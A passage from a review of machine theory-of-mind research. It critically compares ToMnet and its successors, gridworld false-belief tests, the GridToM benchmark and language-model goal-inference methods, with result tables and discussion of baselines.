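It is less clear what the network learned from the past episodes. An observer that recognised a blind actor could predict its next move better without knowing its goal, and the table doesn't give separate results for the three kinds of actor. The paper also gives no lower limit for the loss, although the researchers could have calculated one from the actors' action probabilities.

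### What the summaries reveal

With these actors, ToMnet trained poorly when its character summary had only two numbers. Eight numbers worked, but the researchers couldn't find any pattern in them. They therefore made the character network produce a bell-shaped probability distribution for the summary instead of exact values, and added a penalty to the loss:

β · KL(q ‖ N),

where q is that distribution, N is a standard normal distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The weight β rose from 0 to 0.01 during training. Any information in the summary moves q away from N, so the network keeps only information that improves its predictions enough to justify the penalty.

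Under this pressure, four of the eight numbers stopped carrying information. Of the other four, two separated the three kinds of actor and two encoded the preferred object. For blind actors, the latter two stayed at their default, since a blind actor's behaviour doesn't reveal what it prefers.

The memoryless actors also split into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one following walls by the right-hand rule and the other by the left-hand rule. Learning from behaviour has an advantage here, because a Bayesian observer could have made the same distinction only if someone had thought of wall-following and written it into the hypotheses.

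### How new the test actors were

The test actors hardly differed from the training actors as a group. Both groups had the same task, designs and training method, but the actors came from different random starting points. Because of the colour swaps, the 120 test actors came from only 30 separately trained networks.

With both summaries, ToMnet predicted the two groups about equally well, as one would expect from such similar actors. The loss on the next move was 0.72 for new behaviour by the training actors and 0.73 for the test actors, and the loss on the object was 0.16 and 0.14. When ToMnet had only the mental-state summary, the loss was 0.83 for the training actors and 0.98 for the test actors, which suggests that individual networks had some habits that an observer could memorise. Even so, the experiment tests whether ToMnet can predict another actor of a familiar kind, and provides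 little evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

The paper also has no simple baseline for predicting which object the actor will take. An observer could count which object the actor took most often in its four past episodes and predict that one again. This should often be right for actors that can see, because they were trained to seek the same object every time. The drop in loss from 0.36 to 0.16 shows that the past episodes are useful, but without this comparison it doesn't show that ToMnet does more with them than count.

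ToMnet can predict an actor's behaviour without estimating its rewards, which "Machine Theory of Mind" presents as a difference from inverse reinforcement learning. But a reward function would let an observer predict what the actor will do when circumstances change. If the step cost rose from 0.01 to 0.2, a planner with the actor's rewards could compute which trips were still worth making. ToMnet has no input for the new cost, so it would need to observe new behaviour, and probably be retrained, because its training data only included costs of 0.01 and 0.5.

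### The cost of training

For every experiment except the one with random actors, ToMnet trained on 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million in total. Mao and colleagues report that the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger criticised this figure by comparing ToMnet's goal inference to that of a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned the same way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

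The figure is the amount of data the researchers used, which may be more than the network needed. They chose reasonable-looking settings without tuning them, and did not report how well the network would have done with less data. More examples are also easy to generate in a simulator. The criticism matters more for learning about people, because nobody has tens of millions of human paths with labelled goals.

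Training ToMnet saves little computation with the value-iteration actors, because a Bayesian observer given the procedure that generated them needs to solve only about eight planning problems per maze. ToMnet has a clearer advantage with actors that are trained networks, because no simple planner reproduces their behaviour.

### Past behaviour that changes the predictor

In ToMnet, the character summary is one more input to the prediction network. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, instead use the actor's past to set some of the prediction network's weights. The two layers concerned calculate

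h = σ(W₁x + b₁) and output = W₂h + b₂,

where x describes the current maze and episode and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A second network computes W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ from the past episodes, so each actor gets its own version of the predictor.

This could help when, for example, one number in x indicates that a blue object is on the left. That number should strongly affect the prediction if the actor wants blue and barely affect it if the actor wants pink. Changing the number's weight based on the preference does this directly, whereas a network that receives the preference as an extra input has to learn how to combine it with the number.

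The researchers compared their observer with a ToMnet of about the same size in MiniGrid. An actor had to find a key of its preferred colour and take it to the matching door. There were 32 types of actor, combining four preferred colours, four fields of view and two ways of searching. Some actors searched by walking at random, while others guessed where an object was, went there to check, and guessed again if they were wrong. The observer saw three past episodes and predicted the next move, the preferred colour and the actor's current intention, which was to find, go to or pick up an object.

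In one condition, the training data mixed all 32 types. In two others, the observers trained on one type at a time, spending 30,000 rounds on each and never returning to it. The table gives the percentage of intentions that each observer predicted correctly.

| Training order | ToMnet, random search | Trait-based, random search | ToMnet, guess and check | Trait-based, guess and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
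| All types mixed | 88.1 | 91.0 | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| Guess-and-check actors first | 53.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| Random searchers first | 36.6 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 54.6 |

The trait-based observer was more accurate in every condition, but the order of training made a bigger difference than the observer's design. Training on one type of actor at a time lowered ToMnet's accuracy on random searchers by 35 to 52 points, and the trait-based design recovered at most 11 of those points. Mixing the types is easy in a simulator, but an observer that learns from the people it happens to meet can't choose their order.

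These results also provide little evidence about goal inference, because both observers predicted the preferred colour almost perfectly. The trait-based observer was better at predicting how an actor would search. Its advantage was largest when the actor was about to turn, and the two observers did equally well when the actor walked straight ahead.

### Remembering single events

A short summary can lose a detail from a long episode. The same group's next observer, ToMMY, avoids this by storing every step of the past episodes separately. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, give each stored step a key, which the observer uses to find it, and a value, which holds the information to retrieve. To make a prediction, ToMMY picks the ten moments of the current episode that are most similar to the present state and compares each one with all the keys.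 A stored step with key *k* gets a weight proportional to

exp(cos(q, k) / β),

where q describes the chosen moment, cos measures how similar the two are, and β here controls how sharply ToMMY focuses on the best matches. It then averages the stored values using these weights.

The researchers tested ToMMY in a row of rooms, where the observer could see only the room the actor was in. This addresses a limitation that Rabinowitz and colleagues noted in their own work, where the observer always saw the whole maze. The actor picks up a ball of its preferred colour in the first room, then walks past other balls on its way to a goal in the last room. The observer has to remember the first choice and ignore the later balls.

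All the observers trained on episodes with three rooms. ToMMY predicted the preferred colour better than ToMnet, both with three rooms and when the current episode had five. Its weights were highest for the steps in the first room, especially when the actor picked up the ball, so it appears to have retrieved the relevant event. The paper graphs these results, averaged over four training runs.

Memory alone was not enough for observers to predict that an actor would pick up an object. Actors do this far less often than they walk or turn, and only observers that saw it more often in training learned to predict it.

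### Recent successors

Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin describe ToMnet-N, an open-source version of ToMnet, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, collected by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They generated more varied maps and removed the part of the network that reads past episodes, because they suspected it encouraged shortcuts. The network predicted paths accurately, but they attribute this to pattern recognition and targeted training rather than to inferring mental states. They may be right, but they report no scores and no experiment that separates the two explanations. Without past episodes, their network also can't learn what an individual actor usually prefers, so its behaviour is limited evidence about the original ToMnet.

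*ToMCAT* (2025), which models agents working in teams, keeps ToMnet's division into a character network, a mental-state network and a prediction network. It summarises character and mental state in eight numbers each. *HiVAE* (2026) has separate layers for beliefs, desires and intentions, but its training doesn't check that these match an actor's real mental states. It also treats all actors alike, though its developers plan to add character summaries like ToMnet's. Zhang and colleagues return to a planner, which supplies action probabilities for training their observer in the block-carrying gridworld.

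Doering and colleagues address the problem that nobody can tell what ToMnet's summaries mean. They simulate pedestrians on a network of 24 places instead of a grid, and train their observer on the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs. The observer first estimates both from past trips. Its destination predictor then receives only these estimates and the current path, so a researcher can change an estimated preference and see how the prediction changes.

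This restriction did not make the predictions worse. On combinations of beliefs that were absent from training, the restricted observer predicted the right destination for 51.9 per cent of complete paths, compared with 43.6 per cent for an observer that had the same training labels but could pass any information to the final step.

The observer also responded to changes in the estimated preferences. Halfway along a path, the researchers replaced the estimate with a preference for another category of place, such as food instead of classes. The predicted probability of that category rose by 34 percentage points on average when they wrote the new preference by hand, and by about 15 when they averaged it from the observer's own estimates. Some change was unsurprising, since the observer was built to use this information.

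The approximate Bayes-optimal observer was still better overall. The network had a small lead at the halfway point, but only for pedestrians it had seen in training. For held-out pedestrians, the Bayesian observer led by 40.4 to 36.1 per cent.

The gap was much larger at the end of the path. For familiar pedestrians, the network predicted the right destination in 55.6 per cent of cases, and the Bayesian observer in 93.1 per cent. By then the pedestrian has arrived, so predicting its current location would always be right. Doering and colleagues explain that their network averages over all the steps of a path, without giving the last one extra weight. A learned observer can therefore fail at an easy prediction if its design makes the relevant information hard to use.

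The researchers also tested the network with parts removed. Removing the estimated preferences lowered its accuracy substantially, while removing the estimated beliefs changed it by less than one percentage point. Good predictions of where these pedestrians go are therefore not evidence that an observer has worked out what they believe.

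## Testing whether observers track false beliefs

Testing whether an observer tracks an actor's beliefs requires situations in which the actor would act differently if it knew the truth. If an actor looking for an orange object correctly believes it is behind a wall, an observer can predict the actor's path from the map alone. But if the object has moved without the actor noticing, an observer that relies on the map will predict the wrong destination.

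Psychologists have used the Sally-Anne test since the 1980s to study whether children track false beliefs. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. A child who considers only where the marble is, and not where Sally believes it is, will say the box. Infants and apes can't answer such questions, so experimenters measure where they look in anticipation of a person's action, or whether they seem surprised by what the person does.

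### A Sally-Anne test in a maze

Rabinowitz and colleagues took the same indirect approach because their model, ToMnet, predicts behaviour but cannot state what an actor believes. They used the actors that are trained networks with a memory and can see only the five-by-five block of cells centred on them. The actor must step on a subgoal before taking its preferred object. When it reaches the subgoal, there is a 10 per cent chance that the four other objects instantly swap places at random.

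The actor notices a swap only if it affects cells within its view. If all 24 arrangements are equally likely, the preferred object stays where it was in a quarter of the swaps. An actor that can't see any of the objects should therefore be 92.5 per cent sure that its preferred object is still where it last saw it. Going back there is sensible, even on the few occasions when the object has moved. Because the actors had trained with these swaps, they had also learned to correct their course afterwards.

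For the main test, the researchers built scenes in which the actor sees its preferred blue object, walks away from it to the subgoal, and then has to go back. They moved the actors along this path by force and varied its length, so that the blue object's original cell was sometimes still in view at the subgoal and sometimes not. They then measured how much a swap reduced the actor's probability of turning back:

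[π(back | no swap) − π(back | swap)] / π(back | no swap).

Reductions are relative, so a fall from 80 to 20 per cent counts as a reduction of 75 per cent. A swap made the actors much less likely to turn back when the original cell was at most two cells away, but had no effect on their next move when that cell was further away.

ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including every swap, and it predicted the same pattern. When the objects swapped out of the actor's sight, it predicted that the actor would go back to where the blue object had been.

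Hand-built scenes might be unusually easy, so the researchers also tested ToMnet in randomly generated mazes. They let the actors walk to the subgoal and kept the episodes in which an actor had seen its preferred object on the way. They continued each episode once with a swap and once without, and compared the actor's two sets of action probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

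JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the swap changes nothing and log 2, about 0.69, if the two sets of actions don't overlap. The researchers preferred it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can become very large when one distribution gives an outcome almost no probability.

The actors again reacted to swaps within two cells and ignored those further away. ToMnet predicted large effects for nearby swaps and small ones for distant swaps, but without a sharp limit at two cells. It overestimated how much changes beyond the actor's view would affect the actor. It correctly predicted that an unseen swap would alter the actor's path later, once the actor had a chance to discover the swap. The paper presents these results as graphs, so the size of the errors is hard to judge.

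### Distance and sight

Given the blurred limit, ToMnet may have learned a simpler rule, such as that nearby objects affect an actor more than distant ones. That rule would also predict smaller effects for distant swaps, without considering what the actor can see.

The best evidence that ToMnet does not rely on distance alone comes from an experiment with actors whose fields of view ranged from 3×3 to 9×9 cells. ToMnet had to infer from past episodes how far each actor could see. It predicted that actors with a wide view would respond to swaps at distances where actors with a narrow view would not, whereas a rule based only on distance would make the same prediction for both.

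An actor's range of vision doesn't fully explain its reactions. Actors with a three-by-three view responded more strongly to swaps right next to them than actors with wider views did. The researchers suggest that an actor with a wide view can react a step late because it will still see the object, while an actor with a narrow view might lose sight of it. An observer that predicts this difference has learned about the actors' habits as well as their vision.

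Knowing what another agent can see is only part of tracking its beliefs. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied only this part, using a gridworld based on experiments with chimpanzees. An agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see. To do well, it has to combine the dominant agent's position and direction of gaze with the position of the food. It doesn't need to know what the dominant agent saw earlier, so it can solve the task without attributing a false belief. Labash and colleagues point out that their agent has to act and sees only part of the world, whereas ToMnet learned from labelled examples, saw everything and never acted.

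### Training an observer to report beliefs

Predictions of behaviour reveal only the beliefs that affect what an actor does. In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained ToMnet to predict beliefs directly. To get labels for these beliefs, they gave each actor an extra output that estimates, at every step, the location of each of the four objects and the subgoal. Each estimate is a probability distribution over 122 possibilities, the 121 cells of the maze and "absent". They trained this output against the true positions.

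ToMnet saw only the actors' behaviour and learned to predict their reports. If *b* is the reported distribution for one object and *b̂* is ToMnet's prediction, the loss is

−Σₛ b(s) log b̂(s),

which the researchers add up over the objects. Spreading the prediction evenly over all 122 possibilities gives a loss of 4.80 per object. The lowest possible loss depends on how uncertain the actor is. If the actor spreads its own belief evenly over 40 unseen cells, even a perfect prediction has a loss of 3.69.

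ToMnet predicted that an actor's reported beliefs would change after a swap the actor could see and stay the same after one it couldn't. It also predicted that actors with wider views would update their beliefs about more distant objects, though again without a sharp limit. Its summaries of past behaviour clearly separated blind actors and those with a three-by-three view, but hardly distinguished a seven-by-seven view from a nine-by-nine one. The researchers attribute this to past behaviour containing little evidence to separate those two, or to there being little benefit in doing so.

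The labels are imperfect because the actors' reports do not drive their moves. An actor's memory feeds two outputs, the report and the next move, and training adjusts each for its own purpose. In one of the paper's examples, a swap places the preferred blue object within an actor's view. The actor's reported beliefs change immediately, but its next-move probabilities shift only slightly towards the object, and it turns that way a step later. The report therefore shows what information is available in the actor's memory, but that information does not always determine its next move.

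Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this method will scale. Nobody has such labels for people's mental states, except perhaps their own, and an observer can't predict someone's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

### The objection from training data

ToMnet might have passed these tests because it had seen similar cases in training. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin make this objection about their own network, ToMnet-N, in the workshop volume collected by Alon and colleagues. ToMnet-N did well on a re-created Sally-Anne test, and they attribute this to its training data, about 10 per cent of which was false-belief cases. They note that young children pass such tests with very little exposure to them.

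The 10 per cent figure comes from the original ToMnet paper, where it is the probability of a swap when an actor reaches the subgoal. The share of episodes with a false belief about the preferred object must be lower, because some actors never reach the subgoal, some see the swap, and some swaps leave the preferred object in place. Even a few per cent of 32 million training examples would be a great many, so the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure.

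In the original paper, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained another ToMnet on the same actors in mazes where swaps never happened, then tested it in mazes with swaps. Its predictions showed the same pattern as before. ToMnet therefore doesn't need examples of actors returning to an object that has moved, so memorising such examples can't explain its success. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin report no comparable experiment for ToMnet-N, so their results don't show whether it would fail without false-belief cases in its training data.

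But training without swaps still includes many cases in which an actor ignores an object it can't see. ToMnet could learn from these that objects outside an actor's view don't affect its next move, and then apply this to objects that have just swapped. This would be a real generalisation about what actors respond to, but it wouldn't show that ToMnet represents what they believe.

Comparing two actors in the same place with the same view could help separate these explanations. One would have seen the blue object before an unseen swap, and the other would not have. An observer that tracks beliefs should expect the first actor to return to the old location and the second to search. The paper's tests don't include this comparison because they used only actors that had seen their preferred object.

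Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an observer can learn that others act on mistaken representations simply by watching competent actors that see only part of their surroundings. They don't credit this learning to the design of the network.

### GridToM: two actors and three rooms

Other researchers test false beliefs by asking a language or vision-language model questions about a story. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a gridworld benchmark of this kind. It has 27 maps, each ten cells by seven, with three coloured rooms and two actors. Each map has versions with two starting positions, two starting orientations, six orders of visiting the rooms and two endings, which makes 1,296 pairs of a short video and a written description.

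In one story, a yellow actor watches a white actor enter the red room and close the door. The yellow actor then goes into the green room, and while it is there, the white actor moves to the purple room. The model has to say which room the yellow actor thinks the white actor is in. In the false-belief version, the yellow actor has closed its door and can't see the move, so the correct answer is red. In the true-belief version, it has left its door open and sees the move, so the correct answer is purple.

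That is a first-order question because it concerns an actor's belief about the world, whereas a second-order question is one about a belief about another belief. Here the model must infer where the white actor thinks the yellow actor believes it to be, which depends on whether the white actor noticed an open or a closed green door on its way out. In the false-belief version, the yellow actor opens or closes its door at that moment, so the white actor is wrong about what the yellow actor saw.

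The table gives the percentage of first-order questions answered correctly. "Both" is the share of story pairs for which a model was right in both versions.

| Observer | Input | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | Video and text | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | Video and text | 16.8 | 100 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Video and text | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
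| DeepSeek-VL2-small | Video and text | 68.4 | 43.8 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Video and text | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 14.2 | 100 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Text | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 84.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | Text | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are more useful for judging the benchmark than for judging current systems. GPT-4o and Llama answered every false-belief question correctly, but Llama got every true-belief question wrong. A model that always named the room where the yellow actor first saw the white one would get the same scores as Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that the models rely too heavily on patterns from familiar false-belief tests and overlook the open door.

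LLaVA scored 53 and 43 per cent on the two versions separately, but the "both" column shows that it was right on both in only 0.8 per cent of pairs. Independent guesses at those rates would both be right in about 23 per cent of pairs, so LLaVA must have given the same answer for the open and closed door in almost every pair.

On second-order questions with video and text, no model was right on both versions in more than 17.1 per cent of pairs, while people managed 99.8 per cent. The paper's printed example has an error. In the true-belief version, the white actor sees an open green door, so it should think the yellow actor saw it go to the purple room, but the listed answer is red. The matching story with a closed door has the opposite mistake. People's near-perfect scores suggest the mistake is only in the printed example. If it also affected the answer key, the true-belief scores would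 be meaningless.

Li and colleagues also looked for representations of actors' beliefs inside two of the models. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head, one of the many small units that combine information from different parts of the input, to tell whether a statement about an actor's belief was correct. For many heads, the classifier could do this. They then shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that the classifier associated with correct statements. The share of story pairs with two correct answers rose from 0.8 to 22.0 per cent for LLaVA and from 23.6 to 31.2 per cent for Qwen2-VL. LLaVA's large gain only brought it up to about the level of random guessing.

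### What scripted moves leave out

GridToM's actors follow a script and have no reward functions or policies. The yellow actor does nothing after the white actor moves, so its behaviour gives no evidence of its belief. The observer has to infer that belief from what the actor could see. In ToMnet's test, the observer also has to predict what the actor will do because of its false belief. Baker and colleagues' food-truck study tests the reverse inference, from a student's actions to his beliefs.

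Scripts give designers full control over who sees what, but they also make the stories more likely to contain regularities. In every first-order GridToM story, the correct answer depends only on whether the yellow actor's door is open or closed. A program trained on a few of these stories could get a perfect score by learning to check the door and then name the first or last room.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019) found that biases in earlier sets of questions made it possible to answer them without theory of mind. More recently, Soubki and Rambow, in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, reviewed 16 studies of theory of mind in language models. Almost all checked their questions for problems that people would notice, but fewer than half looked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. None of the studies that looked for such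 patterns found a model that outperformed people.

### Keeping track of the world

A model can also answer a question about a belief wrongly because it is mistaken about the events. GPT-4o was right only 75.9 per cent of the time on simple questions about GridToM's scenes, such as which colours the actors are and which room one of them entered. If a model confuses the rooms, its answer reveals little about how it reasons about beliefs.

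Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, distinguish three possible sources of error. A model may misread the story, lose track of the state of the world as events accumulate, or track the state correctly and still infer the wrong belief or goal. They studied stories about households and conversations, but the same distinction applies to gridworlds.

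PDDL-MIND combines a language model with a program that tracks what happens in the story. The language model first translates the story into a starting situation and a list of events, using a fixed vocabulary of seven actions, such as moving, opening a container or telling someone something. The program then checks each event in order, skipping it if it isn't possible and otherwise updating the state of the world. Finally, the language model answers the question using this checked record. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on two benchmarks, one mainly about a single person searching a home and the other about several people who act and talk.

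| Help given to GPT-4o | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None, only step-by-step reasoning | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| Story translated into events | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| Events also checked and carried out by the program | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| People, for comparison | 82.5 | 93.5 |

Checking the events raised accuracy on FanToM, a benchmark of conversations, from 74.7 to 80.0 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for people. The researchers conclude that models lose marks on these benchmarks mostly because they fail to keep track of events. They read 40 of the answers that were still wrong with the full method. In 13 cases the record was wrong, and in 27 the model had reasoned badly from a correct record. In one of these, a woman sees a bag of chips in the microwave and leaves it there, and the model infers that she was looking for chips.

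Two details weaken the conclusion about beliefs. First, most of the improvement on MMToM-QA came from questions about goals, where accuracy rose from 43.5 to 85.7 per cent. On belief questions, GPT-4o already scored 85.3 per cent without help and 91.0 per cent with it. Second, the program's record lists which objects each person has seen and which remarks they have heard. Working that out is a large part of inferring a false belief, since Sally's mistake follows almost directly from her not seeing the marble move. Yi and colleagues count this as keeping track of the world. If it were counted as reasoning about minds, the benchmarks would test theory of mind more than the paper suggests.

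A gridworld simulator keeps a complete record, so designers can give the observer the true states and each actor's view without a translation step and see which errors remain. GridToM's written stories come close to this check by stating whether the yellow actor can see what happens outside its room. GPT-4o still answered only 14.2 per cent of the true-belief questions correctly from the text alone, so missing information about what the actor could see doesn't explain most of its errors.

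### Inferring beliefs from places people avoid

In the tests so far, the observer could follow what the actor saw. Doering and colleagues' simulator poses a harder problem by assigning false beliefs to pedestrians directly. The observer has to infer from a pedestrian's trips alone which of the 24 places on the street map it wrongly believes are closed. The main clue is that the pedestrian stops going somewhere it used to visit.

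Doering and colleagues trained their observer on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, using eight sets of beliefs, one with every place open and seven with three to five places closed. The observer judged 76.1 per cent of the places correctly. But the pedestrians believed 86.5 per cent of places were open, so an observer that always answered "open" would have done better.

The researchers therefore rely on the F-score for the places believed closed, which was 33.3 per cent. Always answering "open" would score 0, so they conclude that the observer detects false beliefs. Always answering "closed" is a stronger baseline, with an F-score of 24 per cent, because it finds every false belief with a precision of 13.5 per cent.

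A still better baseline names the same nine places for every pedestrian, those closed in two or three of the eight sets. Without looking at any trips, it would have an F-score of about 41 per cent if scores were pooled over all trips. The trained observer's best score during training was 40.4 per cent, so its score is no evidence that it inferred what any particular pedestrian believed.

The poor result may be due more to limited evidence than to the network. Suppose a pedestrian normally makes 15 per cent of its trips to a certain café. By chance, it will skip the café on five trips in a row 44 per cent of the time. If the prior probability that the pedestrian believes the café is closed is 13.5 per cent, five trips without a visit raise it only to 26 per cent. The observer sees only five recent trips, so even a perfect observer would often be unsure. A Bayes-optimal score for beliefs would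 show how much the network could improve.

The researchers also trained an observer on pedestrians with many more false beliefs, each wrongly believing that up to 12 places were closed. The observer's F-score rose to 52 per cent, which the researchers take as a sign that the original data had too few false beliefs to learn from. But the pedestrians now believed that about 30 per cent of places were closed, so always answering "closed" would score 46 per cent. The observer beat that baseline by less than before.

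### Predicting destinations and editing beliefs

The observer also predicts a pedestrian's destination, and Doering and colleagues tested these predictions on two sets of false beliefs kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of destinations predicted correctly. The restricted observer can use past trips only through its estimates of preferences and beliefs, while the unrestricted one has no such limit.

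| Observer | Known pedestrians, half the path | Known pedestrians, whole path | New pedestrians, half the path | New pedestrians, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 34.4 | 51.9 | 38.0 | 55.9 |
| Unrestricted | 28.5 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 44.9 |
| Approximate Bayes-optimal | 34.0 | 94.4 | 39.8 | 94.2 |

The restricted observer did almost as well with new beliefs as with familiar ones. This doesn't show that it inferred the new beliefs, since removing its belief estimates made hardly any difference with familiar ones. The Bayes-optimal approximation, which also has no belief estimates, does about as well or better. A false belief rules out only a few of the 24 places, and the path often shows which way the pedestrian is heading.

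The advantage over the unrestricted observer may not be stable either. When the researchers repeated the training five times for each design, the unrestricted observer did better on ordinary test trips, at 25.3 per cent against 19.6 per cent.

The researchers also edited the belief estimates directly. They stopped trips to one of the pedestrian's favourite places halfway and changed the observer's estimate to one in which the pedestrian believed the destination was closed and the other three places in the same category were open. Under the simulator's rules, a pedestrian never sets out for a place it believes is closed, so the probability of that destination should have fallen to zero.

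It fell by only 1.5 percentage points for known pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. The other three places together gained about 0.6 points. For comparison, editing a preference moved the prediction by 13.5 to 34 points on average. The change was in the right direction, but trips by the same pedestrian are not independent evidence. When the researchers averaged each pedestrian's results first, the drop was clear for new pedestrians (p = 0.0006) and borderline for known ones (p = 0.052).

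Finally, the researchers compared the edited observer with the simulator by giving a simulated pedestrian the same edited belief and letting it choose a new destination. The observer's first choice matched the pedestrian's in 6 to 9 per cent of cases, and the pedestrian's choice was among the observer's top five in 35 to 37 per cent. Random guessing among 24 places would give 4 and 21 per cent. For pedestrians with few false beliefs, the edit did not on average lower the probability that the observer assigned to the original destination, although the edited belief was that this destination was closed.

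## Language and vision-language models as observers

A language model can act as an observer without training on simulated actors. The designer describes the maze and the actor's moves in words, or shows a picture to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Researchers have tried three designs. The simplest is to ask the model directly what the actor wants. In a hybrid system, the model supplies parts of a Bayesian calculation, such as the list of possible goals or the probability of each move, and ordinary software completes the calculation. The third design trains the model by rewarding guesses that explain the actor's moves, as judged using a planner.

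No gridworld goal-inference results appear to be public for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The published tests mostly cover models released between 2022 and early 2026, so they are more useful for comparing benchmark designs than for judging current models.

### Asking for the goal

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* prompts a model with a formal description of the world, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. The model assigns each goal a probability, names the most probable goal or goals and then explains its answer. The four test domains are stacking blocks, a small campus world, delivering packages by truck and moving containers with robots. None is a gridworld, but the task is ordinary goal recognition, with an average of about 14 candidate goals.

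The baseline method uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. It picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those named.

| Observer | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Goals named | Accuracy, all actions seen | Goals named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
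| Landmark method | 44.8 | 1.3 | 98.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 67.3 | 4.9 | 96.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 47.3 | 4.6 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 44.3 | 4.1 | 44.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B (2026) | 3.0 | 0.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |

GPT-OSS appears to beat the landmark method when it is given few actions only because it returns almost five goals per problem. Its precision was 27.6 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for the baseline. Qwen often returned an empty answer after generating thousands of words, so its scores are weak evidence of its ability to infer goals.

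GPT-4o's accuracy stayed flat as it saw more actions, but the extra actions did help it to narrow down the candidate goals. In the block-stacking problems, which had about 20 candidates each, it named an average of 5.3 goals when it saw a tenth of the actions and 2.0 when it saw them all. Its answers included the true goal 44 per cent of the time in the first case and 41 per cent in the second, whereas naming the same number of goals at random would include it 26 and 10 per cent of the time. The researchers' conclusion that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge and doesn't use the additional actions is therefore too strong.

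The result was still poor, because an observer that sees the whole plan has little to infer and can simply carry out the actions in order and check which goal holds at the end. GPT-4o's errors with the whole plan were therefore mostly failures to track the blocks or to use what it had worked out. GPT-5.4 made similar mistakes. In one problem, it had every action but described the wrong final stack of ten blocks.

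The small GPT-OSS may have done better than GPT-5.4 because it reasoned more. It generated between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem on average, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. Models also had to give their probabilities before their explanation, so they could not use the written explanation to work out the answer. In several answers, GPT-4o mentioned relevant evidence in its explanation but did not account for it in its probabilities.

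Some errors probably occurred because the prompt did not mention that actions might be missing from the sequence. When actions are missing, a block can seem to move without being picked up. GPT-OSS once responded to such a gap by giving every goal the same probability, and Qwen labelled a sequence impossible and did not continue.

### Asking for the parts of the calculation

Gelpí and colleagues use a language model for the parts of inverse planning that a researcher would normally write by hand. Their system, LAIP, works in three steps:

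1. The language model lists possible preferences, such as "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican".
2. At each point on the path, it considers each preference separately and estimates how likely an actor with that preference would be to take each available action.
3. The program sees what the actor does and updates the probability of each preference by Bayes' rule.

The first test used the path in which the actor goes to look at the Japanese restaurant, turns back and eats at the Chinese one. GPT-4o had written 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5 per cent. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP gave the correct order of preferences a final probability of 48.4 per cent. GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent when asked directly, which is below the starting probability, and 11.9 per cent when prompted to reason step by step.

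When the Japanese restaurant was open, the same path no longer supported that order, and LAIP gave it 0.3 per cent. LAIP put 41.8 per cent on three hypotheses that fit the path better, for example that the actor chooses at random or takes whatever is convenient, compared with 12.6 per cent under direct prompting. With two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, confidence that the actor preferred Chinese food rose whether the Japanese restaurant was open or closed, because their estimates were based on the actor's last choice and did not account for the detour.

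A second study used ten paths and seven language models. Gelpí and colleagues compared the results with those of an optimal model that does not use a language model. This model assumes that the actor thinks each unseen restaurant has a 95 per cent chance of being open, heads for its favourite by the shortest route and makes a random move 1 per cent of the time. The table shows the correlation between each system's probabilities and those of the optimal model. All the language models date from 2024 except GPT-3.5 (2022) and Mixtral (2023).

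| Language model | LAIP | LAIP, model does the arithmetic | All steps in one prompt | Generic step-by-step prompt | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
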